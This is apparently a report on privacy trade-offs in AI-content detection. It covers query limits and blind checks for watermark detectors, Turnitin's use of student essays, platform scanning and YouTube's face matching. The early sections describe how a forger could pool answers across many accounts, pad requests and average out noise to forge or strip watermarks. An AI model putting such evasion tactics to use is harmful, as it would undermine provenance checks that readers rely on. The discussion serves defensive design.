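A daily limit would slow the forgery attack on VOW. At ten requests a day, one account would need 45 days to make 450 requests. But 45 accounts could make them in a day and pool the answers, so how well the limit works depends on how hard it is to open many accounts. The service would also have to cap the size of each request, because a forger can make fewer requests by asking far more questions in each.

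Tokens wouldn't catch a student who rewrites one essay eight times in an evening, since that stays within the limit. The operator also couldn't ban anyone for a particular query, because it couldn't tell which account sent the query.

### Shorter retention and counts without content

With a short retention window, the operator still sees every query but soon deletes the record. Google's 24-hour signature could reveal a file that somebody uploads repeatedly on the same day. It would miss a forger who returns every other day, and it wouldn't help when a forged document surfaced three months later. Deletion also protects honest users. If a company discovers a leak three weeks late and demands to know who checked the memo, a log kept for a month may identify the person, but a log kept for a day would already be gone.

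As the 2025 order showed, a court can override a short retention window by ordering the operator to stop deleting logs. Users may not hear about the order until later.

Operators could also count each account's checks and store nothing about their content or results. The counts would show bulk checking and might well show forgery, since a forger would send hundreds of tiny VOW requests in a row, while a normal check might be one request with 300 pairs. A forger could pad each request with meaningless pairs to make it look normal, but would still need to send hundreds of them in sequence.

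An operator that logs only how many checks each user makes can't detect illegal uploads, or tell a cheat testing eight versions of one essay from a teacher checking eight essays. The counts can also be sensitive, since a burst of checks by a newspaper could hint at a big story. The operator could instead keep only service-wide totals with a little random noise added, which would show whether use was surging but not who was behind it.

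### Coarser and noisier answers

An operator can also make each answer less useful to an attacker by giving less detail. For images, the SynthID Detector reports only whether it found a watermark, though for video and audio it also identifies the marked segments. GPTZero gives more detail, with probabilities and highlighted sentences.

If a detector answers only yes or no, someone trying to remove or forge a watermark can't see whether a small edit helped. Under the green-red test with a threshold of 4, for example, a text that scores 3.9 and one that scores 0 both come back as "not detected". Honest users lose information too, because a teacher can't tell a near miss from ordinary human writing. Coarse answers also reduce the information leaked without eliminating it. Luan and colleagues note that comparing the answers to nearly identical queries can still reveal what a summary answer seems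 to conceal.

Suppose the operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the z-score before comparing it with the threshold of 4. The text from the earlier example, with 140 green tokens out of 200, scores about 5.7. With the noise, it would fall below 4 and go undetected about 5% of the time. The greater harm would be to human writers, whose work would be wrongly flagged more often. Scores for human text already vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise would raise that to √2, or about 1.41. The chance of a human text reaching 4 would rise from about three in 100,000 to about one in 430.

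The operator could restore the old false positive rate by raising the threshold to about 5.7, but the detector would then miss the marked text about half the time. This much noise would be hard to justify in a school. Less noise would reduce accuracy less but also give less protection. People could also average out the noise by submitting the same file repeatedly, unless the service always returned the same answer for it.

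Neither method identifies an abuser. They make each query worth less, so they work best with a limit on the number of queries.

VOW can't use either defence as it stands, because the user's own software calculates the score, so the service has no final answer to round off or blur. Hiding individual colours from the user would require a different protocol.

### What a blind check takes away

A blind check that hides an honest user's text from the operator also hides a repeat abuser's. If one account sends 40 requests, an operator that can read them can tell whether they are 40 different essays or 40 versions of one, but it can't do so with a blind check. Luan and colleagues divide existing defences into those that make the detector's decision harder to probe and those that look for related queries, and say blinding rules out the second group.

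The table shows what an operator could still notice under four arrangements, assuming tokens have a daily limit and the user's IP address is hidden when they spend one.

| Arrangement | Who is asking | What they submit | One essay in 40 versions | 450 requests from one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check with login | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Blind check with login | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
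| Ordinary check with tokens | Hidden, unless the file names them | Visible | Visible, but not the sender | Hidden, but the daily limit slows them |
| Blind check with tokens | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, but the daily limit slows them |

The conflict between hiding submissions from operators and detecting abuse is limited in practice. Blind checks currently exist for green-red watermarks, and operators can spot the known forgery attack on these watermarks by the number of requests. Comparing submissions matters most for classifiers, which VOW's method can't easily handle.

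A forger with 45 accounts is harder to stop. An operator that could read the queries might notice that all 45 accounts were working on the same text and shut them down together. An operator that couldn't read them would see only 45 light users. Whether this matters depends on how easily people can get extra accounts, and requiring a Google, Apple or OpenAI login would at least make that take some effort.

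### What the law allows operators to keep

California and the EU both limit what a company may log according to the log's purpose, so the company's choice of defence against misuse affects what it may keep. Under California's "strictly necessary" limit, a log that names users is harder to justify if tokens would control misuse just as well. The same could be true of compulsory sign-in. Google could reply that it needs accounts to enforce daily limits, and tokens wouldn't fully remove that need, since somebody still has to decide who gets them.

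The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only to the extent necessary. It also doesn't require organisations to collect identifying information merely to comply with the regulation. A detector that uses anonymous tokens therefore wouldn't have to start identifying its users just so that they could request their data.

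These rules limit what operators choose to keep, but they don't stop a court from ordering them to keep more, or override duties to report and preserve illegal images.

### Measuring abuse at open and closed detectors

The experiments show that forgery is possible when the detector answers queries without restriction, but they don't show how often anyone tries it. Neither does Google's figure of a million requests a day, which counts all use. If one request in 100,000 were abusive, Google would face ten a day, few enough for staff to review individually. At one in 1,000, there would be 1,000 a day, and the case for automated monitoring would be much stronger.

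Google is well placed to find out, because in October 2026 it opened its portal, previously limited to vetted journalists, to almost anyone with an account. It could compare the two periods and publish how many accounts repeatedly hit the daily limit, how often people uploaded altered copies of the same file, and how many accounts it blocked. The raw numbers will rise because more people now have access, so the comparison should use rates per account or per thousand checks. It should also include forged marks found in circulation, since the most skilful abusers may never trigger an alert.

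OpenAI could make a similar comparison by giving a randomly chosen group of outside users access to its text detector. Its public image check is a poor substitute for this test, because people attack images and text in different ways.

Operators should also publish how they found each confirmed case of abuse. If request counts and daily limits would have caught nearly all of them, operators would have little reason to keep logs with names or content. If most were found only by comparing the submitted files, a blind check, in which the operator cannot see the files, would have missed them.

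## What happens to student work after a check

Anonymous tokens and blind checks protect people who choose to run a check, but students rarely have that choice. People disagree about whether a student who clicks "agree" because a grade depends on it has consented to the check, and whether that click also counts as consent to what the detection company later does with the essay.

Turnitin matters most here because of its size. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the company serves more than 71 million students worldwide and 98% of UK universities.

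### From course software to the archive

Students at the University of Turku in Finland submit essays through Moodle, a course website that passes the text to Turnitin. They accept Turnitin's terms the first time they submit. According to the university's *Turnitin End-User License Agreement*, students also choose with each essay whether to let the software send their name and email address. Without that permission, Turnitin can't store the essay for assessment.

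Blackboard's *Improve EULA Workflow for Turnitin Submissions* (2025) says that students who decline Turnitin's terms in Blackboard, another course system, see a message that they can't submit online and must ask the instructor for another way. The University of Western Australia's *Turnitin User Agreement* (2025) says that students must click "agree" and that the agreement is with Turnitin's maker, "not your lecturer or UWA".

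According to its privacy policy, Turnitin (2026) receives not only the essay but also the student's name, email address, institution and year of study, along with the IP address, the device and the times of use. Its software compares the essay with web pages, publications and other students' papers, then sends the teacher a report. If the university has bought and switched on the AI detector, the same upload also produces an AI score.

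The essay then normally joins the database that Turnitin uses to check later papers. Under the terms for EU users that Turku reproduces, Turnitin stores it "indefinitely in encrypted form" unless the university gives other instructions. Turku's copy is old, since it relies on Privacy Shield, a data-transfer arrangement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. The 2026 policy is no stricter, because it sets no fixed period and lets Turnitin keep personal information for "legally permissible business purposes". Instructors can have Turnitin check an assignment's essays without adding them to the database, but students don't control that setting.

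Students can't delete their own essays from Turnitin. Under the licence, they have to identify each paper to an administrator at their institution, who passes the request to Turnitin. A graduate who wanted 40 essays removed would have to list all 40 for a university they had already left. The university can ask Turnitin directly to delete its users' information at any time, so in practice it has much more control over the archive than students do.

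### What students and universities agree to

Under the licence Turnitin (2025) sent to a Mexican university in July 2025, students keep ownership of their essays but grant the company a "perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable" right to use them for providing its services and "improving the quality of the Services generally". The right continues after a student stops using Turnitin. Students also agree not to file a takedown notice accusing Turnitin itself of infringing their copyright.

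*Soul Remedy* quotes earlier terms, broader in one respect, under which students let iParadigms, the company then behind Turnitin, "display, disclose, archive and otherwise use" their papers in connection with its services. The current licence names two purposes, but the second, improving the services, is vague. It could mean fixing a fault in the plagiarism search or training a new AI detector.

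Universities sign a separate contract that students normally don't see and that can be more specific. The University of Ottawa posted one such clause, Turnitin's *Data Usage Rights* (2025), which may have been only a proposal. It lets Turnitin train its AI detector on a university's submissions only if the university has switched the detector on and doesn't keep its papers in a private archive. It also forbids Turnitin from giving submissions to outside AI companies for training. Under such a clause, a university that turned the detector off because of doubts about its accuracy would also keep its students' essays out of the detector's training data.

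In another paragraph of the clause, Turnitin describes its uses as creating "purely statistical data" such as word counts, which is not entirely consistent with training a detector on the essays themselves.

### The students who sued

A US court first considered the archive after four high-school students sued iParadigms in 2007. Their schools required them to submit work through Turnitin and gave a zero to anyone who refused. The students registered the copyright in their papers, wrote on them that they did not agree to archiving, and clicked to accept the agreement anyway because they needed the grade. Sharon's law-review comment on the case, *Do Students Turn Over Their Rights When They Turn In Their Papers?*, argues that the service has a "fatal flaw" in how it operates, despite its honest purpose.

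The district judge ruled for the company in 2008, finding that the click had created a binding contract and that the archive was fair use, a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the decision on fair use alone. It found that storing whole papers to detect plagiarism served a very different purpose from the students' own and didn't compete with the papers in any market.

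The appeals court's ruling means that Turnitin didn't need the students' permission under copyright law to keep their papers for comparison. The court didn't decide whether the students had made a valid contract, so the ruling doesn't establish that they consented. Training a commercial AI product on the papers would be a different use, and a court would have to consider fair use again. British law has no general fair-use defence, so the wording of the licence matters more there.

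### The 2026 licence dispute

*Turnitin considers using students' submitted work to train AI tools* (Sandford, 2026) reports that Turnitin announced a new version of the licence in early July 2026. The University Times' *British and Irish Students Express Concern Over Turnitin AI Policy* (2026) quotes the disputed clause, which allowed Turnitin to use submissions for "improving or developing AI tools" and for its other products and services, as long as they were in "aggregated, anonymised, and/or de-identified form". Students who refused could not have submitted work through Turnitin and would have risked failing.

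Turnitin planned to launch the new terms on Tuesday, July 14, but paused the launch for 60 days the day before, after UK university bodies intervened jointly. In *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes*, Piatt (2026) announced the pause to University of Sussex staff and added on July 23 that Turnitin had ruled out any change during the 2026–27 academic year.

Turnitin has postponed the proposal but not withdrawn it. Imtiaz (2026) reports in *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism* that Queen's University in Canada says the company promised no change before September 1, 2027, and at least 30 days' notice of any later one. Dickinson (2026) reports in *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays* that Turnitin will redraft the terms with UCISA, a professional body for university technology staff. Dickinson is an officer of York's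 students' union, which has campaigned against the change.

In August, the University of Southampton said it would not renew its Turnitin contract after 2026–27 because Turnitin still intended to "revisit implementing" the terms the following year. The university's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* bars courses that started on or after September 14 from using Turnitin. They use SafeAssign, a plagiarism checker built into Blackboard.

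Glasgow, by contrast, told students on October 5 that the proposed new terms would have breached its existing contract and that it would have stopped using Turnitin if they had gone ahead. Gargan (2026) reports in *University of Glasgow Assures Students No Submitted Work Will Be Used To Train AI* that the university also said its data protection agreement prevents Turnitin from training AI on Glasgow students' work "now or in the future".

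Warwick said nothing would change during the academic year, while its students' union called on the university to stop using Turnitin (Oliver, 2026, *Changes to Turnitin’s license agreement spark outrage amongst UK universities*). Aberystwyth, which had lobbied against Turnitin's new license terms, has a contract until July 2027 and is considering Blackboard as a replacement. Loughborough welcomed Turnitin's assurances.

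Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported on November 23 that University College London (UCL) would phase out Turnitin's Feedback Studio for submission and marking during the current academic year. UCL attributed the decision to the proposed licence.

Some universities are leaving for reasons other than the proposed terms. The University Times lists Westminster and Newcastle among those that won't renew, but Westminster's stated reasons are that running two submission systems causes confusion and that plagiarism matching can't catch original text written by AI. Dickinson includes Sussex among those moving away, although Sussex had told staff in July that its planned changes to submission were separate from the licence. Southampton and UCL are the clearest cases of universities acting because of the proposed terms.

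### Turnitin's denials and the proposed terms

Turnitin has denied several times that it trains AI on student work. The denials differ in scope, and most cover less than the clause that caused the dispute.

| Turnitin's statement | Relayed by | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It has never trained a generative AI model on student papers and has no plans to | Sandford, quoting the University of Bristol | Training detectors and other AI that doesn't write text |
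| It doesn't pass submissions to other companies to train AI models | Sandford, quoting the University of Bristol | Training by Turnitin itself |
| It doesn't use student work to train Clarity, its writing tool | Times Higher Education | Training its other products |
| It will not train AI models on any submitted work | Gargan, summarising the University of Glasgow | Very little, if the summary is exact |

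Generative AI produces text, images or other content. A detector doesn't, so Turnitin could train one on millions of essays without contradicting the first denial. The proposed clause covered all "AI tools" and "other products". Carrillo makes the same point, noting that Turnitin's detection tools are AI models.

Turnitin has more or less confirmed this reading. A spokesperson said in Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) that the company may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools. Turnitin's privacy policy of February 2026, five months before the proposal, already let it develop AI models for writing, grammar and plagiarism detection with de-identified student data, where the law and its customer contracts permit. The July clause would have put a similar permission, with fewer limits, into the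 agreement that students themselves accept.

The Glasgow statement is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. If Turnitin promised in writing not to train any AI on submitted work, training its detectors on that work would break the promise. The promise may cover only Glasgow, which didn't adopt the AI detector when Turnitin launched it in 2023, or the university may have summarised a narrower promise. Publishing Turnitin's letter would show which.

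Turnitin told universities in a circulated statement that it had "no plans" to use student essays to train generative AI, but Dickinson points out that this doesn't bind the company. Dickinson also notes that removing names addresses privacy but not copyright, because adding an essay to a training set still involves copying it. Under York's rules, students license their work for "the purposes of examination", which seems to leave no room for product development.

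Because the clause joins aggregated and de-identified data with "and/or", Turnitin could have satisfied it with the form that protects students least. Aggregated data might be a table showing the average length of 10,000 essays, which would reveal nothing about any one student. A de-identified essay might be the whole text without the name, including a paragraph about a parent's illness.

Turnitin has a reasonable case for wanting the essays. A detector trained on real student writing would probably make fewer mistakes on it, and those mistakes harm students. Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London told Times Higher Education that he thought the company was making sure it had the right permissions, though he had no inside knowledge. He added that universities and students don't recognise the value of the data they hand over.

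### What US and European law require

In the United States, a student's consent is not what makes an ordinary Turnitin check lawful. The student-records law FERPA generally requires written consent before a university shares identifiable information from a student's records. But a university may treat an outside company as a "school official" without asking students if the company meets four conditions:

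- It does work that the university would otherwise give its own staff.
- It has a legitimate educational interest in the records.
- The university directly controls how it uses and keeps them.
- It uses the information only for the purpose for which it received it.

Turnitin's US contracts rely on this exception. FERPA also lets universities release records once they have removed everything that could identify a student, so it probably wouldn't prevent training on properly de-identified essays. The contract would have to prohibit that. Students can ask to see their records and correct errors, but FERPA gives them no right to have an essay deleted. They can complain to the Department of Education, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they can't sue under FERPA.

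European law leads to a similar result in a different way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, consent is valid only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advises public bodies that they can seldom rely on consent because of their power over people. Universities usually rely instead on their public duty to assess students. Turnitin's EU terms state that consent is "not required" and that students are "obliged" to provide their data.

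Turku's consent prompt therefore implies that students have a choice, but the terms don't give them one. Britain's data protection regulator warns organisations against this, because asking for consent is "misleading and inherently unfair" if they would process the data anyway. It would be more honest to tell students what will happen to their essays than to ask them to agree.

Under the GDPR, Turnitin is a processor, meaning it handles data on the university's instructions. If it used essays for its own purposes, it would itself become responsible for that use and need its own legal basis. A university's duty to assess students doesn't obviously cover developing a company's products.

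Turnitin could avoid the GDPR by making the essays truly anonymous, but that is difficult. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, even if the examiner doesn't know whose answers they are. As long as Turnitin kept the original essay with the student's name, it could match a nameless copy to its author by searching its own archive.

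### When a teacher uses a free website

A teacher who pastes an essay into a free detector may get a similar AI score, but the legal position is very different because the student hasn't seen any terms and the university hasn't signed a contract limiting what the company does with the text.

| | Turnitin under a university contract | Free website chosen by a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| What the student knows | Has clicked through the terms | Often nothing |
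| Who can have the essay deleted | The university | Usually only the teacher, if they know how |
| FERPA | No consent needed if the company meets the school-official conditions | Written consent needed if the essay identifies the student |
| GDPR | The university needs a legal basis and a contract with the company | The same rules apply, but there is usually no contract |

A teacher could argue that they are a school official with a legitimate reason to check the work. That would justify the teacher's own access to the essay, but the website would still have to be under the university's control. In 2014 guidance, the US Department of Education advised schools to be careful with "click-wrap" services, whose terms a user accepts by clicking. It recommended limiting which staff may accept such terms and checking whether the provider can change them without notice. Few free websites would negotiate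 their terms with a single teacher.

Removing the student's name helps, and FERPA may no longer cover an essay that has no other identifying details. But the law also protects information that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the student. An application essay about being the only Syrian refugee in a small town would still identify its author. The University of Minnesota's consent rule means teachers don't have to judge this case by case.

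If a teacher pasted a student's personal essay into the free website without a name and the student found out six months later, the student would have to ask the company to find it by its content. By then the company might already have used the essay to improve its service, as GPTZero does with text from its website. A contract could forbid that use, so requiring a contract for every detector would do more than banning a single detector by name.

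### Recording how students write

Some universities and companies prefer to record the writing process rather than judge the finished essay. In July 2025, Turnitin introduced Clarity, a product in which students write assignments in Turnitin's own editor. According to IT Brief UK, it tracks their activity throughout and includes an optional AI assistant. TechIntelPro's *Turnitin launches Clarity to promote responsible AI in education* describes reports to the teacher that separate pasted from typed text and summarise the student's chats with the assistant.

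Records of how an essay was written could help an innocent student. Suppose a detector flags an essay as AI-written, but the log shows four sessions over nine days, 600 deleted words, and an argument that the student moved from the end to the beginning. A misconduct panel would have much better evidence than the detector's percentage, and the student wouldn't have to search for old drafts after the accusation.

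The record is less useful against a determined cheat, who can retype an AI's answer from a phone or use a program that imitates human typing. Honest students who draft on paper, dictate, or work in another program may also look guilty, because their text can appear as one large pasted block. Disabled students who rely on dictation software could attract suspicion this way. A missing or odd log is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

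Recording how a student types an essay is a serious intrusion on privacy. A full log for a 1,500-word essay would contain roughly 9,000 key presses or more, each potentially with its own time, plus everything the student wrote and then deleted. A deleted sentence might mention a pregnancy or criticise the lecturer. The times would show if the student worked at three in the morning, and a slow or irregular rhythm might hint at an injury. Typing patterns can also help identify a person.

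Turnitin's privacy policy covers keystrokes, mouse clicks, session times and editing actions. The company may use this data to find faults and improve the product, and may use de-identified data, including "writing behavior", to develop AI models. The writing data a student uses to answer a false accusation could therefore become training material for the company whose detector flagged the work.

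Teachers can build up a picture of a student even without Clarity. Turnitin's authorship report compares a student's submissions to help investigators judge whether one person wrote them all. In release notes from January, Turnitin (2026) announced that investigators could see the AI score for each submission in that report. In further notes, Turnitin (2026) describes a dashboard that staff can search by student name or ID and filter by flags and priority. A false flag from a student's first year could therefore appear alongside their final dissertation and every essay in between.

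Students lose less privacy if they keep the record of their writing process themselves. Westminster's Grammarly licence includes Authorship, a tool that tracks how a text was written, and the university presents it as optional for students who want to show that their work is authentic. Ordinary word processors such as Google Docs also save earlier versions. An accused student could show this history to a panel and otherwise share nothing. This works only if the university doesn't treat students without a record as suspects, because that would make keeping one compulsory in practice.

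### What a real choice would look like

The July proposal caused alarm partly because universities disagreed about which agreement would prevail. Southampton believed continuing to use Turnitin would mean accepting the new terms, while Glasgow believed its contract already ruled them out. A university could settle this by stating in its contract that no terms a student accepts can give Turnitin more rights than the university has agreed to, and that any new use of essays needs the university's signature. It should publish the clause so that students don't have to rely on a summary.

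The Canadian writer Downes asks how a student who accepted Turnitin's terms to get a grade could object if the company later changed them. Blackboard's software lets Turnitin reset a student's acceptance when the licence changes, so the student would see the new version. But a third-year student could hardly give up a degree to avoid the new terms. Fixing the terms for the length of a student's course would solve this better than giving the university 30 days' notice.

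Papers could be deleted on a schedule, for example once the deadline for appeals has passed, without students having to ask for each one. This would make copying harder to catch. If a student in Leeds hands in an essay that a friend wrote in Cardiff two years earlier, Turnitin can spot it only if the friend's essay is still in the archive. Lancaster warns that a university's in-house tool would struggle with this case, and suggests that universities could build a shared system and control the data themselves.

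SafeAssign offers another compromise. It checks essays against the university's own archive and a global database of student submissions. Blackboard treats adding a paper to the global database as voluntary, so students can have their work checked without sharing it with other universities. SafeAssign looks only for copied text, though, so a university that switched to it would need another way to deal with AI writing.

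Deletion is fully effective only if it happens before any training. A company can delete an essay from its archive in seconds, but that doesn't remove any influence the essay had on a classifier already trained on it. Retraining the model without one student's work would be expensive.

A university that wants real consent to training on student work can ask for it separately, after the student has submitted, with "no" as the default and no effect on the grade. In a comparable example from the European Data Protection Board, a public school may ask students for permission to print their photographs in a magazine, provided that those who refuse lose nothing. Turnitin would get fewer essays this way, and perhaps a less representative sample, but it could pay for them or offer students something else in return.

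The check itself is harder to make optional, because cheats would be the first to refuse. A fair alternative would keep the same deadline and marking but replace the outside check with, for example, a ten-minute conversation about the essay. In a course of 300 students, these conversations would take the teacher one hour if 2% of students chose them and 15 hours if 30% did, which many departments couldn't manage without extra staff.

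Universities could show whether students have a real alternative to the check by publishing how many use it and whether those students are referred for misconduct more often than others. If almost nobody declined the check, an anonymous survey could show whether students were content with it or afraid to refuse.

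## What platforms learn from scanning uploads

Social media platforms check posts for AI-made material without being asked. YouTube's software examines every new video, whereas a teacher chooses which essays to put through a detector. By November 2025, more than 1.3 billion TikTok videos had been labelled as AI-generated, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, later put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content. Both counts include labels that creators added.

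People disagree about how much of their users' content platforms should scan to find what AI made. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has told the company to invest in stronger detection. Its *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* concerns a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa, which a Facebook page posted during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The video got more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. The Board found that Meta relied too heavily on users to disclose that a video was AI-made.

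Some governments now require platforms to check uploads for AI-made content. China has required platforms to review and label it since September 2025, according to Indicator. In India, rules that took effect in February 2026 widened platforms' duty to detect it proactively, and Mondaq reports that the largest platforms must also verify it by technical means. Software can't pick out AI-made posts without also examining human-made ones, so these duties affect people who have never used AI.

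### How platforms check posts

Reading marks already in the file is the least intrusive method, because the platform has the file anyway. Meta says its systems look for industry-standard signals in posts. They label AI-created content "AI info" and put the information in a menu if AI only modified the content. The platform learns that the user worked with an AI tool, and may also learn which one from Content Credentials.

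Many files lose their marks before they reach a platform, so platforms also run classifiers. Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically labelled videos when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* refers only to "new internal signals", without explaining them. Creators can usually correct a wrong label, but not if they used YouTube's own AI tools or, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, if the file contains C2PA metadata. Read literally, the metadata rule would include genuine footage from a camera that signs its recordings. YouTube probably doesn't mean this, since its announcement limits the rule to metadata showing that a video is fully AI-generated.

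A classifier's guess can have consequences beyond a label. YouTube may penalise creators who "consistently" fail to disclose AI use, which requires it to keep some history for each account. *Social media updates and new features to know this week* (Blackann, 2026) reports that LinkedIn is cutting the reach of suspected AI spam. People whose posts reach fewer readers may not know that a classifier caused it.

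Posts can also become training material. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues improve their detector by continuously collecting social media posts. Continuous collection helps the detector keep up with new AI models, but it gives the operator a reason to keep posts after checking them.

Other platforms use an outside firm. Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* reports that Substack readers can request a scan of any post, note or comment longer than 100 words. Scanning a public post exposes little new text, but it can create a record that one user suspected another of using AI. Writers can also scan drafts, which nobody else may have seen. On X, anyone can tag a bot run by the detection company Hive and ask whether a post is AI-made. The bot replies in the thread,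 according to Hive's *Introducing New Free X Bot To Analyze and Detect AI-Generated Content* (2025), so anyone who can see the thread can see the question and the verdict.

| Type of check | Example | What it can add to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading marks in the file | Meta's "AI info" label | That the user worked with an AI tool, and perhaps which one |
| The platform's own classifier | YouTube's automatic label | A guess about the video, and whether the creator contested it |
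| An outside firm's classifier | Substack's scans with Pangram | Which reader checked which writer; the firm may also receive the text |
| A mark that the platform adds | TikTok's invisible watermark | A hidden sign in the file that only TikTok can read |

TikTok puts its watermark on content from its own AI tools and on files that users upload with Content Credentials. TikTok says the mark will give it "more context around changes made to content". Users can't read the mark, so they have to rely on TikTok's account of what it contains.

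### YouTube's search for faces

YouTube's likeness detection looks for one person's face in other people's videos. It opened to members of YouTube's Partner Program in October 2025 and to creators aged 18 and over in May 2026, though it is still unavailable in some countries. YouTube describes the process on its help page:

1. The person agrees to a biometric search, submits a government-issued ID and records a short video of their face.
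2. YouTube uses that video, and images from the person's own uploads, to make a likeness template, a set of numbers describing the face.
3. When anyone uploads a new video, the software finds the faces in it and compares them with the templates.
4. Possible matches go to a review list, where the person can request removal or leave the video up.

YouTube says the ID check prevents abuse of the tool, which is a real risk because the review list can include genuine footage as well as fakes. If a stalker could enrol somebody else's face, YouTube would alert the stalker to new videos of that person, for example at a wedding or a protest.

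YouTube stores the face video, the person's full legal name and the template for up to three years after they last signed in. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same terms in mid-November. A creator who signs in every week never reaches the limit, so YouTube can keep the data for as long as the feature is on. Turning the feature off deletes all three items, but information from the ID also goes into the person's Google payments profile, which they have to clear separately.

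Other people can see some of this information. If several people enrol through one channel, everyone with access to its review list sees their legal names, which matters to a creator who performs under another name. YouTube staff who handle a removal request may see a still from the face video.

In August 2026, YouTube announced that uploaders would see who filed a likeness claim against their video and whose face or voice it concerned, according to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026). Someone using such a claim, which can block a video completely, to remove a harasser's fake would therefore have to identify themselves to the harasser, unless a representative could file without naming them.

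YouTube is also adding voice matching to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). The feature is due later this year (Stout, *Made on YouTube 2026*). People who enrol already agree to let YouTube process the audio in their videos for voice matching.

### People who never enrolled

YouTube's software has to examine every face in a video to find the few that belong to people who enrolled. The company confirms that this includes the faces of adults and children who have never heard of the tool. It says it discards their data immediately and can't identify them.

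YouTube relies on consent to process the data of people who enrol and on "legitimate interests" to process everyone else's. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests can justify processing ordinary personal data, but using biometric data to identify people needs a stricter basis, such as explicit consent. YouTube argues that it identifies only people who agreed.

The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices suggest that consent from only some of the people scanned may not be enough. They give the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to spot VIP guests who have consented. The Board considers this unlawful unless the other guests consent too, because the system has to scan them to find the VIPs. The guidelines aren't a court ruling, and a regulator might treat uploaded videos differently from a camera in a hotel lobby, but the method is much the same.

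Mistaken matches are another problem, and YouTube hasn't published an error rate. Suppose a million people have enrolled, the average video shows three faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. Each video would need three million comparisons and have a 0.3% chance of a false match. At the roughly 20 million daily uploads YouTube reported in 2025, that would produce about 60,000 false matches a day. Each enrolled person would see one about every 17 days on average, and could quickly dismiss it.

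False matches would matter more if they involved non-public videos. PPC Land reports that likeness claims can apply to private and unlisted videos, which suggests that YouTube scans those too. YouTube's help page doesn't say whether a private video can appear in someone's review list. If it can, a false match could show a family's private recording to a stranger.

### What critics said and how YouTube replied

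The main criticism of YouTube's deepfake tracking tool in 2025 concerned AI training. CNBC's *YouTube's new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025) reported that the tool was tied to Google's general privacy policy, which lets the company train AI on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI on creators' biometric data, and that it used the data only to verify identities and run the tool. It said it would consider clearer wording in the sign-up form but wouldn't change its policy.

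The published terms have since become more specific. In March 2026, YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* said that Google didn't use the data to train its generative AI models. The help page now says Google doesn't do so "without your consent". A separate, optional box lets YouTube use face and voice templates to improve likeness detection, and people can withdraw that permission later. These terms address much of the original complaint, though YouTube could still ask for broader consent.

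Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti told CNBC that they wouldn't advise their clients to enrol. Both run companies that sell likeness protection, so they have a commercial interest in the question. Arrigoni worried that YouTube would hold a person's name together with their facial biometrics, which could help someone make a synthetic copy of that person.

Google already has footage of creators' faces from their YouTube videos, even if they don't enroll in the tool. CNBC earlier reported that Google trained its video generator, Veo 3, on some of the platform's videos. Enrolling adds a verified link between a creator's face, legal name and ID, which is most sensitive for people who don't use their real names online. One commenter quoted in Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) was "100% on board, up until the ID upload".

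YouTube's tool also has real benefits. Mikhail Varshavski, a doctor with more than 14 million YouTube subscribers, told CNBC that he used it to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week. He worries that fakes will give his viewers dangerous medical advice. But the first fake he found, an advert for a "miracle" supplement, was on TikTok, which the tool doesn't search.

TikTok began testing its own likeness detection tool with some US creators in July 2026. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes* reports that an outside company, Jumio, checks the ID and a live selfie. TikTok says it doesn't retain ID documents, but that statement doesn't cover what Jumio keeps. Outside companies can also expose IDs. In October 2025, Discord said that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

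According to TikTok's sign-up screens, it searches only AI-generated content for the creator's face. That could spare most people in ordinary videos from face matching, but the search would miss any fake that TikTok hadn't already recognised as AI-made.

### Fingerprints made on the user's own device

StopNCII, a service run by Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, helps adults stop the spread of their intimate images without asking for a face template or an ID. The person selects an image on their phone or computer, and the website computes a fingerprint of it on that device. Only the fingerprint leaves the device, and StopNCII shares it with participating platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which look for matching posts.

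This fingerprint changes little when a photo is slightly altered, unlike the hash in a signed detection result. PDQ, a widely used method that Meta developed, summarises a photo's pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. The fingerprints of two unrelated photos differ in about 128 places. A compressed copy's fingerprint might differ from the original's in ten, and Meta suggests treating 31 or fewer differences as a match. Heavy cropping can still prevent a match.

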